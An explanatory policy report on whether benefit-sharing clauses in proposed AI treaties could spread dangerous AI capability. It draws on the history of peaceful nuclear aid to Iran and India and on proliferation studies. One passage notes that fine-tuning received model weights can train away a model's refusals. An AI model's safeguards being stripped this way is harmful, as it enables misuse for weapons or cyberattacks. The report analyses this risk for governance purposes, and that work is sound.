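# Whether Benefit-Sharing Clauses in AI Agreements Would Spread Dangerous Capability

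## What benefit-sharing clauses promise

Several proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) would limit dangerous development and offer the states that accept the limits a share of the technology's benefits. The provision that makes this offer is called a benefit-sharing clause. It may promise access to AI systems, access to the computers and expertise behind them, or a share of the money they earn. The usual model is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which most states renounced nuclear weapons in return for a right to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of help in obtaining it.

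The main objection also comes from the nuclear precedent. Supplier states provided reactors, materials and training for peaceful purposes, which gave some recipients, including India and Iran, part of what a weapons programme needs. A clause in an AI agreement might likewise spread dangerous capability, meaning an AI system's ability to give substantial help with mass-casualty weapons, major cyberattacks or the building of more dangerous AI. It might also spread latent capability, meaning the people, equipment and materials that would let a state build a weapon or a dangerous AI system soon after deciding to. Proliferation is the spread of either to actors that lacked it. Whether a clause would cause much proliferation depends heavily on what it provides, and the existing drafts are vague about that.

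### The nuclear bargain

Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons, producing fissile material or using that material for power was secret by default. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a different approach in his *Atoms for Peace Speech* to the United Nations on 8 December 1953. He asked the governments that held nuclear materials to contribute part of their stocks to an international agency, which would guard the material and allot it to agriculture, medicine and electricity supply (Eisenhower, 1953). According to IAEA History's *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Speech at the UN General Assembly, 1953*, the agency was meant from the start both to promote peaceful uses and to protect humanity from the spread of nuclear weapons.

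The Atoms for Peace speech soon became policy, and the Eisenhower Library traces a range of peaceful atomic programmes to it. Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act in 1954 to allow a civilian industry and cooperation with other governments. The United States then supplied research reactors, fuel and training to dozens of countries. Part of the reasoning was that other states would eventually learn the technology, so an early supplier could at least require a pledge of peaceful use and checks on whether the recipient kept it.

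The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 with both of the jobs Eisenhower had proposed for it. It never became the large bank of nuclear material he had described, and most aid went directly from one government to another. But it still helps member states use nuclear technology and checks that they do not divert material to weapons. The agency calls these checks "safeguards", but this report calls them "nuclear inspections" because AI developers use "safeguards" for the protections they build into their models.

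The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, turned the exchange into law. Under Article I the nuclear-weapon states promise not to pass on nuclear weapons, under Article II the other parties promise not to acquire them, and under Article III those other parties accept inspections. The peaceful side of the bargain is in Article IV. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the official text from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, has it in two paragraphs:

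- The first protects every party's "inalienable right" to study, produce and use nuclear energy peacefully, "without discrimination", as long as the party keeps to Articles I and II.
- The second commits all parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful uses. Parties in a position to help must also cooperate in developing such uses further, especially in states without nuclear weapons and with due regard for the needs of developing areas.

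Article IV gives states the freedom to develop the technology and a duty to help others with it. It does not list technologies, define how much exchange is enough, or mention enrichment or reprocessing, which can produce bomb material as well as reactor fuel. States still dispute whether the right covers these processes. The bargain nevertheless remains central to the treaty. Pandey (2026), in a briefing for an Indian defence institute, quotes preparatory papers for that year's review conference that list the right to peaceful uses among the treaty's main goals, alongside non-proliferation and disarmament. The same papers criticise repeated failures to reach consensus.

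### How developers make an AI model and how people use it

An AI clause would cover AI systems instead of reactors and fuel. Most of these systems are general-purpose models, which can write text and computer code, answer scientific questions and carry out tasks on a computer. What a model does depends on its weights, a list of numbers that often runs to hundreds of billions or more. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run and alter the model.

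Developers find good values for the weights by training, starting from random ones. The model predicts the next fragment of a word (a "token") in a stretch of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. This process repeats across the training text. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), puts some of the largest known training sets at more than 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 128 million books. Later rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions, solve problems and refuse harmful requests. These refusals, together with filters and deliberate gaps in the model's knowledge, are its built-in safeguards.

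All of this takes compute, the processing power of large numbers of specialised chips. Engineers measure a training run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and a large run needs trillions of trillions of them. Dennis and colleagues cite estimates of $78 million for the compute that trained OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. Few companies and even fewer governments can pay for that and also find the chips and engineers.

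Fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, costs a small fraction of what the original training did. A health ministry might fine-tune a model on local treatment guidelines or in a local language. Someone else might use the same technique to train away the model's refusals. Whoever receives the finished weights can build on them without paying for the first training run, so the expense of that run is a poor guide to what a recipient needs.

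Running a model also takes compute, though a single user needs very little compared with a training run. Most people use hosted access, in which a user types a request into an app, or a program sends one through an application programming interface (API), and the provider's computers run the model and return the answer. The weights stay with the provider, who can keep records, block certain requests or close the account. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download and cannot control the copies afterwards.

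### What the AI drafts offer

Andrea Miotti, at the AI company Conjecture, drafted one of the earliest full treaty texts, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). The treaty would ban the development of AI systems above a set amount of training compute and regulate those in a band below it. In its only sentence on benefit sharing, Article VII, each party promises to work in good faith towards "effective measures" by which the gains from "safe and beneficial" AI would be "distributed globally".

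Almost every term in that sentence is open to interpretation. Article I of the draft defines nine expressions, including "compute" and "dangerous artificial intelligence systems", but not "safe" or "beneficial". Even if "safe" means "not dangerous", Article VII doesn't specify whether it includes models in the regulated band, which are legal but risky enough to need special precautions. Article II bans the transfer of systems above the cap, but below it the "measures" could be anything from free medical software to copies of model weights. It is also unclear who would receive the benefits. "Distributed globally" seems to include states that never joined, in which case the clause gives them no reason to join. Parties are required only to work towards measures, so one that negotiated sincerely but delivered nothing would have met its obligation.

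The other detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose researchers regard AI far beyond human ability as a probable cause of human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap training and constantly monitor large clusters of AI chips. The draft has no article dedicated to benefit-sharing. Its preamble mentions preserving access to the benefits of AI, and in the discussion that introduces the draft, the researchers suggest using "benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure for allowed use" to encourage other countries to join.

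The articles set rules on who may own and trade what. Article I allows only parties to carry out AI activities that require international supervision, and to own chips and chip factories that could lead to superintelligence without that supervision. Article VI sets a presumption of approval for AI chip sales between parties and of refusal for sales to anyone else. The rules for chipmaking equipment are stricter. Even a sale between parties needs the consent of every member of the Executive Council, which would at first be only the United States and China. The members would weigh the risk that the buyer diverts the equipment or leaves the agreement. Scher and colleagues say the rules differ because chips stay useful for a few years, while a factory can keep producing them for many. They most fear that a country will join, build up a chip industry and then withdraw. A withdrawing state would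 have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment during a one-year notice period.

Scher and colleagues describe the right to keep and use chips under supervision as a "positive incentive" to join, and they compare it to nuclear inspections. A state without nuclear weapons may hold nuclear material because the IAEA checks what happens to it, as the agency does at more than 700 declared facilities. The comparison holds for the freedom in Article IV's first paragraph but not for the duty in the second, because a presumption of approval lets a willing seller deal with a willing buyer but obliges nobody to sell, lend or subsidise anything. A poor country that signed would get permission to buy chips it might not be able to afford. Under Article XIII, parties also gain no access to models they did not train unless the owner grants it.

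The draft is open-ended in other ways. Article II defines "AI chips" and "AI hardware" but not "AI infrastructure", and "allowed use" seems to mean whatever the other articles do not forbid. An appendix mentions "pooled resource mechanisms" that would spare countries the cost of fully independent AI programmes, but does not describe how they would work. The draft also does not fully exclude outsiders. Scher and colleagues point out that Article VI alone would not stop a non-party from renting monitored chips in a member state over the internet, although parties could choose to ban both that and API use.

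*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is closely related to the 2025 agreement by Scher and colleagues. It appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Like the agreement, it denies access to non-parties (Article I), and its trade rules (Article VI) are much the same. But its Article III also lets member states make voluntary contributions to "capacity-building activities", including "beneficial uses of safe AI", and again leaves "safe AI" undefined. The agreement has no such provision, so this is the nearest that either text comes to the second paragraph of Article IV.

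All three texts are proposals, and no such treaty is in force. The website text is described there as illustrative, and its writers say they are not well versed in international law. In MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account from May 2026, the institute's staff do not expect governments to adopt the agreement without earlier steps, and they outline a gradual route that begins with joint declarations and chip tracking. The gaps are therefore unsurprising, since negotiators would have to fill them anyway, but they mean that nobody can judge a clause's proliferation risk from its wording.

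### What states could share, and why they might

Dennis and colleagues give the most useful list of what might fill those gaps. They define benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. This definition covers aid programmes and company discounts as well as treaty clauses. They divide the options into three groups, which roughly follow the stages of producing AI.

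| What is shared | Forms it can take | What the recipient gains |
|---|---|---|
| Development resources | Chips or rented computing time, technical training, data, details of training methods | Means to build or adapt its own systems |
| Access to AI systems | Apps, APIs, open-weight models, with subsidies or lower prices | Use of a finished system and, with the weights, the power to change it |
| Financial proceeds | A share of company profits, tax revenue spent through aid, a global fund | Money for any purpose, AI included |

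The groups correspond only loosely to risk. An app and a set of downloadable weights both count as access, but the provider keeps control of the app and loses control of the weights. Money is not fully separate from the other two groups because, as Dennis and colleagues observe, a recipient could spend it on AI resources.

They also distinguish three motives for sharing. The first is economic growth and development in poorer countries. The second is technological self-determination, a country's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs without undue outside control. The third is geopolitical, as states at the frontier of AI may share to win allies and markets, or to bring others into common safety rules. A clause in an arms-control-style agreement mainly reflects this third motive. Dennis and colleagues describe one version, similar to Atoms for Peace,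 in which the United States would form an alliance of countries committed to safe development and to keeping high-risk models away from non-members.

Governments with different motives will want different goods. Cheap access to a finished system, or cash, may do a great deal for growth. But a government that cares about self-determination will probably ask for chips, engineers and training methods. These bring it closest to an indigenous capability, which is the ability to make the technology without a foreign supplier's consent. The offer that best persuades such a government to sign may therefore be the one a supplier has most reason to withhold.

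Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing may increase risk. Wider access would let more people misuse AI, for instance to develop biological weapons, and some forms of access would make it impossible to recall a system after a problem was found. Extra resources could also bring more competitors to the frontier, where pressure to release products quickly may crowd out safety testing. They think the harm could entirely outweigh the benefits. They explain how this could happen but do not estimate how likely it is. They consider some kinds of sharing, such as funding basic digital infrastructure, low-risk enough to start at once.

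### Four questions for anything a clause would share

A useful first question about any offer is what the recipient can do with it. An AI-generated flood forecast is useful for planning around floods and little else. A cluster of chips will run whatever its operator loads, and an engineer who has worked on a frontier model can apply that experience to civilian or military projects.

Shared benefits also differ in how easily anyone can monitor their use. The provider of a hosted model can examine the requests it receives, though a harmful one may look innocent. Inspectors might watch a data centre. Nobody has a comparable view of how a downloaded model is used on a private machine, or of what a returning trainee teaches colleagues.

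Even if a supplier detects misuse, it may be unable to stop it. Dennis and colleagues see cloud computing as having an advantage here, because a supplier can grant, adjust or withdraw access as needed. Chips held in another country are harder to take back, and skills and copied weights are effectively impossible to take back.

A clause should be judged by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what would exist without it. For some goods that risk may be close to nil, because the recipient would soon have had the same thing anyway. Dennis and colleagues report that people in more than 150 countries had downloaded openly available models, such as Meta's Llama 2, hundreds of millions of times. Scher and colleagues, whose agreement is far stricter than most, accept that it could not prevent people from using models whose weights are already public. A clause that gave a government one of those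 models would therefore add little risk. It would add more if it supplied advanced chips that export controls now keep from that government.

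## How peaceful nuclear aid fed weapons programmes in Iran and India

Peaceful nuclear aid can contribute to a bomb because civilian and military programmes share materials, equipment and skills, but how much it contributed has varied a good deal. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied. Aid contributed less directly in Iran, which got its centrifuges from smugglers. Lawful American and European aid, to which accounts often trace Iran's enrichment programme, mattered mainly in other ways.

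### Enrichment and reprocessing

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope (variety of atom) that most readily sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Most power reactors need fuel with 3% to 5% uranium-235, many research reactors need close to 20%, and weapon designers want about 90%. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. To enrich uranium, Iran first converts it into uranium hexafluoride (UF6), which turns to gas when warmed. The gas then goes into centrifuges, cylinders that spin so fast that the slightly heavier molecules containing uranium-238 drift towards the wall. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant links many of them into cascades, in which each stage passes richer gas to the next.

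The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, and a state that has made reactor fuel has done most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. If a plant lost none of those 7, it would have to remove 825 atoms of uranium-238 to reach 4%, a typical level for reactor fuel. Removing another 140 would bring the share to 20%, and about 27 more would bring it to 90%, which is weapons-grade. Real plants lose some uranium-235 in their waste, but roughly nine-tenths of the effort of making weapons-grade uranium comes before the 20% mark.

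The other route to a bomb is plutonium. In a running reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which stays in the fuel. To recover it, workers dissolve the spent fuel in acid behind heavy shielding and separate the plutonium chemically, a process called reprocessing. The plutonium can go into new reactor fuel or into a weapon, and the IAEA treats 8 kg as enough for one bomb. A state with a reactor therefore still needs a way to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel before it can make a weapon, and suppliers have usually been much more reluctant to share either.

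### American and German aid to Iran

Iran and the United States signed a civil nuclear cooperation agreement in 1957, under Atoms for Peace. It provided for technical help and the lease of a few kilograms of enriched uranium. The agreement added almost nothing to Iran's ability to build a weapon at the time, since the country had no reactor and hardly any nuclear engineers. But it started a programme that later governments could expand, partly with engineers who trained abroad.

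The United States supplied Iran's first major piece of nuclear equipment, the Tehran Research Reactor, which started up in 1967. It produces 5 megawatts of heat, less than a five-hundredth of what a large power reactor produces. The original American fuel was weapons-grade, at about 93% uranium-235. But the United States sent only around 5 kg of it, and the IAEA's threshold for one bomb is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched form. Iran could not make more, and American deliveries stopped after the 1979 revolution.

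The reactor was more useful to Iran as a place to practise. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), Iranian scientists irradiated about 7 kg of uranium oxide there between 1988 and 1992, in connection with a project to make medical isotopes. They processed 3 kg of it in shielded boxes and separated a small amount of plutonium. The uranium had been exempt from inspections since 1978, and Iran reported neither the experiments nor the plutonium until 2003. Its officials said they had wanted to learn about the fuel cycle and gain experience in reprocessing chemistry. The peaceful equipment clearly added to Iran's latent capability, but only modestly. Iran never built a reprocessing plant, and inspectors who monitored the relevant facilities in 2007 saw no sign that the work was continuing.

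In the 1970s the Shah planned a far larger programme of up to 20 power reactors. The West German firm Kraftwerk Union began building the first two at Bushehr, on the Persian Gulf, in 1975. The work stopped after the revolution, as did most other foreign projects. Iran estimated that its unfulfilled contracts with French, German, British and American organisations were worth around $10 billion, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2007). Iran said one of these contracts, signed in 1976, was for a pilot plant to enrich uranium with lasers. Iran secretly ran its own laser programme from 1991 to 2000, but it never produced a significant amount of enriched uranium.

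The Germans left an unfinished building site at Bushehr, which Iraqi aircraft bombed during the war of 1980–1988. Russia took over the project in 1995 and completed one reactor in 2011. Russia supplies the reactor's fuel and takes it back after use. Bushehr therefore gave Iran neither enrichment nor reprocessing technology, but it did give Iran a reason to want enrichment, because a country that plans a fleet of power reactors can plausibly say it needs to make fuel for them.

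### Argentine and Chinese help

In the mid-1980s Iran looked for new suppliers. It approached organisations in Argentina, France, Germany and Spain about finishing Bushehr, and tried to buy research reactors from Argentina, China, India and the Soviet Union. The IAEA's 2007 account describes all these attempts as unsuccessful, but Iran obtained some smaller things.

Argentina agreed in 1987 to convert the Tehran reactor to run on uranium enriched to just under 20% instead of 93%, and in 1993 it delivered about 116 kg of the new fuel. The reactor could keep working without weapons-grade uranium, so the deal appeared to reduce the proliferation risk. Argentina did not provide the means to make the fuel. But when the supply ran low some 15 years later, Iran used the shortage to justify enriching uranium to the same level itself.

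China's aid was more closely related to the enrichment programme. China supplied small research reactors for a nuclear centre at Isfahan and, in 1991, shipped natural uranium to Iran. The IAEA (2003) established that the shipment included 1,000 kg of UF6, the compound used in centrifuges, and 400 kg each of two other uranium compounds. A state may buy natural uranium for peaceful use, but Iran was obliged to report the shipment and did not. China confirmed the delivery some twelve years after it took place, and only after repeated enquiries from the agency.

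Iranian engineers used 1.9 kg of the UF6 to test centrifuges in a Tehran workshop in 1999 and 2002. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Failed to Disclose Its Atomic Steps, Agency Says* identified the material in these tests as Chinese. Iran at first told inspectors that the missing gas had escaped through leaking valves. The quantity was tiny by industrial standards, but the engineers needed some UF6 to find out whether their machines enriched uranium.

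A Chinese organisation also provided the technology for converting uranium ore into UF6. Under American pressure, China dropped its plan to build the conversion plant in 1997, but Iran kept the drawings and built the plant at Isfahan itself. Between March 2004 and November 2007 the plant produced about 266 tonnes of UF6, all under IAEA surveillance. Of the technology Iran received lawfully, this probably helped enrichment the most, but it did not include the centrifuges, which were the hardest part.

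### The Khan network

Those came from a black-market network around Abdul Qadeer Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's bomb programme. In the 1970s Khan had worked at an enrichment plant run by the European company Urenco in the Dutch city of Almelo, and he was later accused of stealing its centrifuge plans. Two former Iranian diplomats described several trips he made to Iran starting in 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran-Pakistan Atomic Link Seen*. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, said that a reported visit was about missiles. In 2004 Khan confessed on television to passing on nuclear technology.

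In 1987 Iran received a one-page offer of a sample centrifuge, plans for a complete plant and materials for 2,000 machines, according to documents circulated by the UN (2006). Iran maintains that it took only parts of two disassembled centrifuges, with drawings and specifications. The design was the P-1, an early Pakistani model. In February 1987 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation asked the prime minister to approve the purchase and wrote that the work should stay fully confidential. The prime minister endorsed the request five days later.

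The purchase produced little for years. Iran told the IAEA that only three researchers worked on centrifuges between 1987 and 1993. The network then sold Iran more P-1 equipment, most of which Libya had originally ordered, and delivered it between 1994 and 1996. The equipment was so poor that the sellers gave Iran drawings of the more advanced P-2 as compensation at a meeting in Dubai in 1996. Iran did not test a P-1 successfully until the end of the 1990s. It bought special steel, aluminium and vacuum equipment abroad and made components in workshops that mostly belonged to military industrial organisations. By November 2007 it was running 2,952 centrifuges at Natanz, in 18 cascades of 164.

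The network provided designs and samples, and Iranian engineers spent more than a decade learning to reproduce them. Libya bought from the same sellers but had got no further than small test cascades when it gave up its weapons programme in 2003. Iran's larger industry and its trained nuclear staff probably explain part of the difference. Peaceful aid had helped to build up that staff, although its effect is hard to separate from that of Iran's own universities and factories.

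Iranian officials told the IAEA that they turned to the black market because nobody would sell them fuel-cycle technology openly, and the failed negotiations of the 1980s fit this account. But Iran was also at war with Iraq, which was using chemical weapons against it, and secrecy would have suited a government that wanted the option of a bomb. The 1987 centrifuge documents came with 15 pages on turning UF6 into uranium metal and casting it into hemispheres, a shape used in bomb cores. Iran said it had not asked for these pages. In 2007 the agency could not determine the programme's original purpose, but in 2015 it concluded that Iran had done coordinated work relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003. Suppliers' refusals may have influenced how Iran obtained its centrifuges, but they only weakly explain why it wanted them.

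### How a research reactor justified 20% enrichment

By 2009 the Tehran reactor had nearly used up its Argentine fuel. Iran asked the IAEA to help it find more, and that October the United States, Russia and France proposed an exchange. Iran would send out about 1,200 kg of its low-enriched uranium, Russia would enrich it further and France would make it into fuel. This would have kept the reactor running and removed most of Iran's enriched uranium from the country. Iranian negotiators, who doubted the fuel would ever arrive, wanted a simultaneous exchange on Iranian soil. The talks failed, and in February 2010 Iran began enriching to nearly 20%, saying it needed fuel for the reactor, which made medical isotopes.

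Iran did need fuel for the reactor, which made isotopes for hospitals, and in 2012 Iranian engineers loaded it with fuel they had produced themselves. But Iran soon enriched far more uranium than the reactor needed. By late 2013 it had made more than 400 kg of UF6 at this level, enough to last several decades at the rate the reactor had consumed the Argentine fuel. Iran justified most of the remaining work towards weapons-grade uranium by citing a reactor that the United States had supplied for research and Argentina had converted to make it safer.

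The 2015 nuclear deal capped Iran's enrichment at 3.67% and removed most of its enriched uranium. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran resumed enriching to 20% in January 2021. That April, days after sabotage at Natanz, it began enriching to 60%. Officials again cited medical isotopes, but the Tehran reactor still runs on fuel enriched to about 20%, and no civilian use in Iran required 60% uranium in the quantities it went on to produce.

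### The programme in late 2026

The last full estimate of Iran's enriched uranium stock is for 13 June 2025, the day Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign that the United States later joined. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) puts the total at 9,874.9 kg, including 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60%. If enriched further, that 440.9 kg would in principle be enough for ten bombs by an IAEA yardstick, according to Ynetnews' *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock is 'long overdue', IAEA report says*. The agency is supposed to verify such material every month, but since the attacks it has been unable to say how much Iran has or where it is.

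Iran had declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, the day before the bombing began. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June but have never seen it. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency still did not know in November 2026 exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, and the United States and Israel attacked again from 28 February 2026. Inspectors visited Bushehr in early June, but no other declared facility in the preceding months.

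Diplomacy has not restored access. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council for failing to meet its inspection obligations. Action there is unlikely, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), because Russia and China opposed the vote and can veto any action. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said Iran would accept verification as part of a wider agreement. By late November talks with the United States had stalled over the enriched uranium, as Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026) reported.

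In December Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the country could rebuild the damaged sites with its own technical expertise. Press TV, which reported his remarks in *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026), is Iranian state media and has an interest in showing resilience. But the claim is plausible, since Iran has designed and built its own centrifuges for years and no longer depends on the sellers who got it started.

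### The Canadian reactor in India

India's first bomb used material from a reactor that came as foreign aid. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply the reactor, known as CIRUS, under the Colombo Plan, a Commonwealth development programme. The United States provided about 20 tonnes of heavy water. CIRUS started up at Trombay, near Bombay, in 1960. At 40 megawatts, it had eight times the power of the reactor in Tehran.

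The design of CIRUS mattered even more than its size. A reactor needs something to slow its neutrons, and ordinary water absorbs so many of them that the fuel has to be enriched. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, absorbs very few, so CIRUS could run on natural uranium. India had uranium and learned to make the fuel itself, so Canada could not control the reactor by withholding fuel. The design was also well suited to making plutonium, and at full power CIRUS could produce roughly enough for one bomb a year.

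India opened a reprocessing plant at Trombay in 1964 to extract the plutonium, drawing on methods that the United States had made public in the 1950s. On 18 May 1974 it exploded a device containing CIRUS plutonium under the desert in Rajasthan. Indian scientists had designed the device themselves, but Canada and the United States had provided the means of making the plutonium, and obtaining such material is usually the main obstacle to a first weapon. India therefore did not need a smuggling network like the one Khan used to supply Iran.

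India denied breaking its agreement with Canada, which limited CIRUS to peaceful purposes, and called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". That description was more plausible in 1974 than it sounds now. The United States and the Soviet Union had both tested nuclear explosives for digging and mining, and the NPT, which India never signed, has an article on sharing the benefits of such explosions. But Canada had warned India in 1971 that it would regard any explosion using Canadian-supplied material as a breach. Canada had no way to check India's compliance, because the agreement dated from before the IAEA opened and relied on India's promise without any inspections.

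India might well have tested a nuclear device without CIRUS. It had strong physicists and a government willing to fund them, and in 1985 it completed a larger plutonium-producing reactor, Dhruva, on its own. But its engineers had 25 years of experience with CIRUS by then, so Dhruva is poor evidence of what they could have done unaided. The safest conclusion is that the aid brought the test forward, probably by years.

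### Equipment, materials and political cover

The three main reactors were all supplied for peaceful use, but they carried very different risks. CIRUS made bomb material in quantity whenever it ran, and India could fuel it without foreign help. The Tehran reactor was too small to produce much plutonium, but it could produce enough for Iran to learn how to separate it. Bushehr is by far the most powerful of the three but has contributed the least to weapons work, because Russia controls its fuel and Iran cannot reprocess it. A promise to share "reactors" would have covered all three despite their different risks.

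Materials are easier to count than skills, but inspectors could only count what somebody reported. The Chinese UF6 went unnoticed for over a decade because Iran concealed it and the supplier took years to confirm the sale. Even a small amount of material could matter a great deal if it was available when the programme needed it. Iran needed less than 2 kg of UF6 to test its first centrifuges, while the 5 kg of weapons-grade fuel from the United States seems to have brought Iran no closer to a bomb.

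The "peaceful" label gave Iran more political cover than it gave India. India needed it mainly to defend a test it had already carried out. Iran used its civilian programme to defend enrichment for more than two decades, including with machines that no peaceful agreement had supplied. When Iran admitted its secret work to the IAEA in October 2003, the head of its atomic energy organisation wrote a letter citing the "inalienable right" to peaceful technology in Article IV of the NPT. The IAEA quoted the letter in its report that November. A benefit-sharing clause written as a general right could give a state the same defence for AI technology it had obtained outside the agreement.

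Ending nuclear aid to Iran and India did not remove the capability it had already given them. The United States stopped delivering fuel to Tehran, but Argentina supplied it instead. Canada cut off nuclear cooperation after India's 1974 nuclear test, but India kept running the Canadian-supplied CIRUS reactor until 2010.

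## What studies of nuclear aid found and how far they apply to AI

The cases of India and Iran show how peaceful nuclear aid can contribute to a weapons programme, but not how often it does. Dozens of other countries accepted similar help and never tried to build a bomb. Political scientists have therefore looked for a pattern across nearly all states. Some found that peaceful aid makes nuclear weapons more likely, while others found that nuclear power programmes make almost no difference. Much of this apparent conflict comes from differences in what they counted as aid.

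### Cooperation agreements

Peaceful nuclear aid usually begins with an agreement in which one government promises another technology, materials or training. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) studied more than 2,000 such agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that countries receiving this aid were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete one, especially if they also faced security threats. The finding applied even to aid that suppliers tend to regard as harmless, such as training scientists or providing a research reactor. He concluded that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

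Fuhrmann thinks aid affects a government's willingness to build a bomb as well as its ability. Engineers gain skills and equipment from a civilian programme, which makes a weapon look cheaper and quicker to build. His 2008 dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, gives South Africa as an example. The United States helped with the country's peaceful programme in the 1960s, and the South African government began a weapons programme in the 1970s, after its scientists had made good progress.

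The dissertation also describes an earlier version of the method. For each country and year, Fuhrmann counted all the agreements signed so far, reasoning that a supplier cannot take knowledge back. He then estimated whether a higher total made a weapons programme more likely, after allowing for income, industry, rivalries, alliances, trade and type of government.

The total is a crude measure because it counts an agreement to build a reactor the same as an agreement to train a few technicians. Luxembourg has 63 agreements in the dissertation's figures, and India has 39. Israel, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea all built bombs, but none is among the 30 countries with the most agreements. Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) responded to Fuhrmann's article in the same journal, under the title *Correspondence*, and Fuhrmann replied. Matthew Kroenig, one of the four respondents, had already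 published a study with a much narrower definition of aid.

### Help with enrichment, reprocessing and weapon design

In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) counted only "sensitive" aid, which he defined as help with designing or building a weapon, a significant amount of weapons-grade material, or help with an enrichment or reprocessing plant that could produce it. He excluded reactors, scientific exchanges and help with uranium mining. Twelve countries received sensitive aid, starting with China in 1958.

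Kroenig argued that a proven design lets the recipient skip years of development, and that experienced technicians can pass on tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire by doing the work. When China supplied Pakistan with enrichment technology in the early 1980s, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was fully running. Importing technology may also cost less than developing it at home, and a faster programme gives other governments less time to stop it.

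He followed 156 countries from 1945 to 2000 and estimated the risk that each would acquire a bomb in a given year. Countries that had received sensitive aid had about eight times the risk of otherwise similar countries. Among the 18 countries with active weapons programmes, the recipients had a little over four times the risk of the rest. Domestic industry made an even bigger difference, with countries above a basic threshold for steel and electricity production having about thirty times the risk of those below it.

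These figures rest on very few cases. Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in the period, and of these only China, Israel and Pakistan had received sensitive aid. Given Kroenig's reported standard error, the eightfold estimate is compatible with anything from about twice the risk to nearly thirty times. The main result held when he removed each of the three countries in turn, so the direction of the effect is fairly secure, but its size remains uncertain.

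Four of the twelve recipients built a bomb, including North Korea, which did so in 2006, after the period Kroenig studied. His measure records only whether a country received help, so a little help counts as much as a complete plant. He presents Egypt as a country that failed to get a bomb because it lacked substantial foreign help, but his own list includes France helping Egypt with reprocessing from 1980.

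The three successful recipients are also an odd guide to benefit sharing, because their suppliers had strategic reasons to help a friendly state towards a bomb. France gave Israel a weapon design along with a reactor and a reprocessing plant. China gave Pakistan a design and highly enriched uranium, and the Soviet Union helped China partly to strengthen it against an American attack. Kroenig's study is therefore good evidence that the technology is dangerous, but weaker evidence about what happens when suppliers share it for civilian use and try to limit it to that use.

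Alexander Montgomery argued in 2005 that states without tacit knowledge would struggle to build a bomb even with foreign help. In a later book chapter, *Stop Helping Me*, he considered cases in which assistance impedes a nuclear programme. Libya, which made little progress with the Khan network's centrifuges, fits his view. Pakistan fits Kroenig's, because its supplier sent technicians as well as equipment. The two views are compatible if equipment helps a great deal when experienced people come with it but little otherwise.

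Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow examined aid from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014). Using records of the agency's technical cooperation projects since 1972, they found that projects on the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps from uranium ore to spent fuel, were linked to proliferation. Their examples include uranium projects in Pakistan and North Korea. A state with its own uranium has less need of a foreign seller who might insist on inspections, so help with uranium can contribute to proliferation even though ore is far from being bomb material.

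### Why power programmes have rarely led to bombs

Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, compared countries that had power reactors, working or under construction, with countries that had none. He preferred reactors to agreements as a measure because more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data had signed an agreement on nuclear power but never started building a power reactor.

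Between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries had a nuclear power programme and never pursued weapons. Only Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan started a power programme before a weapons programme. Of these five, only Argentina had a power reactor running when it began weapons work, and scholars disagree about whether it ever wanted a bomb.

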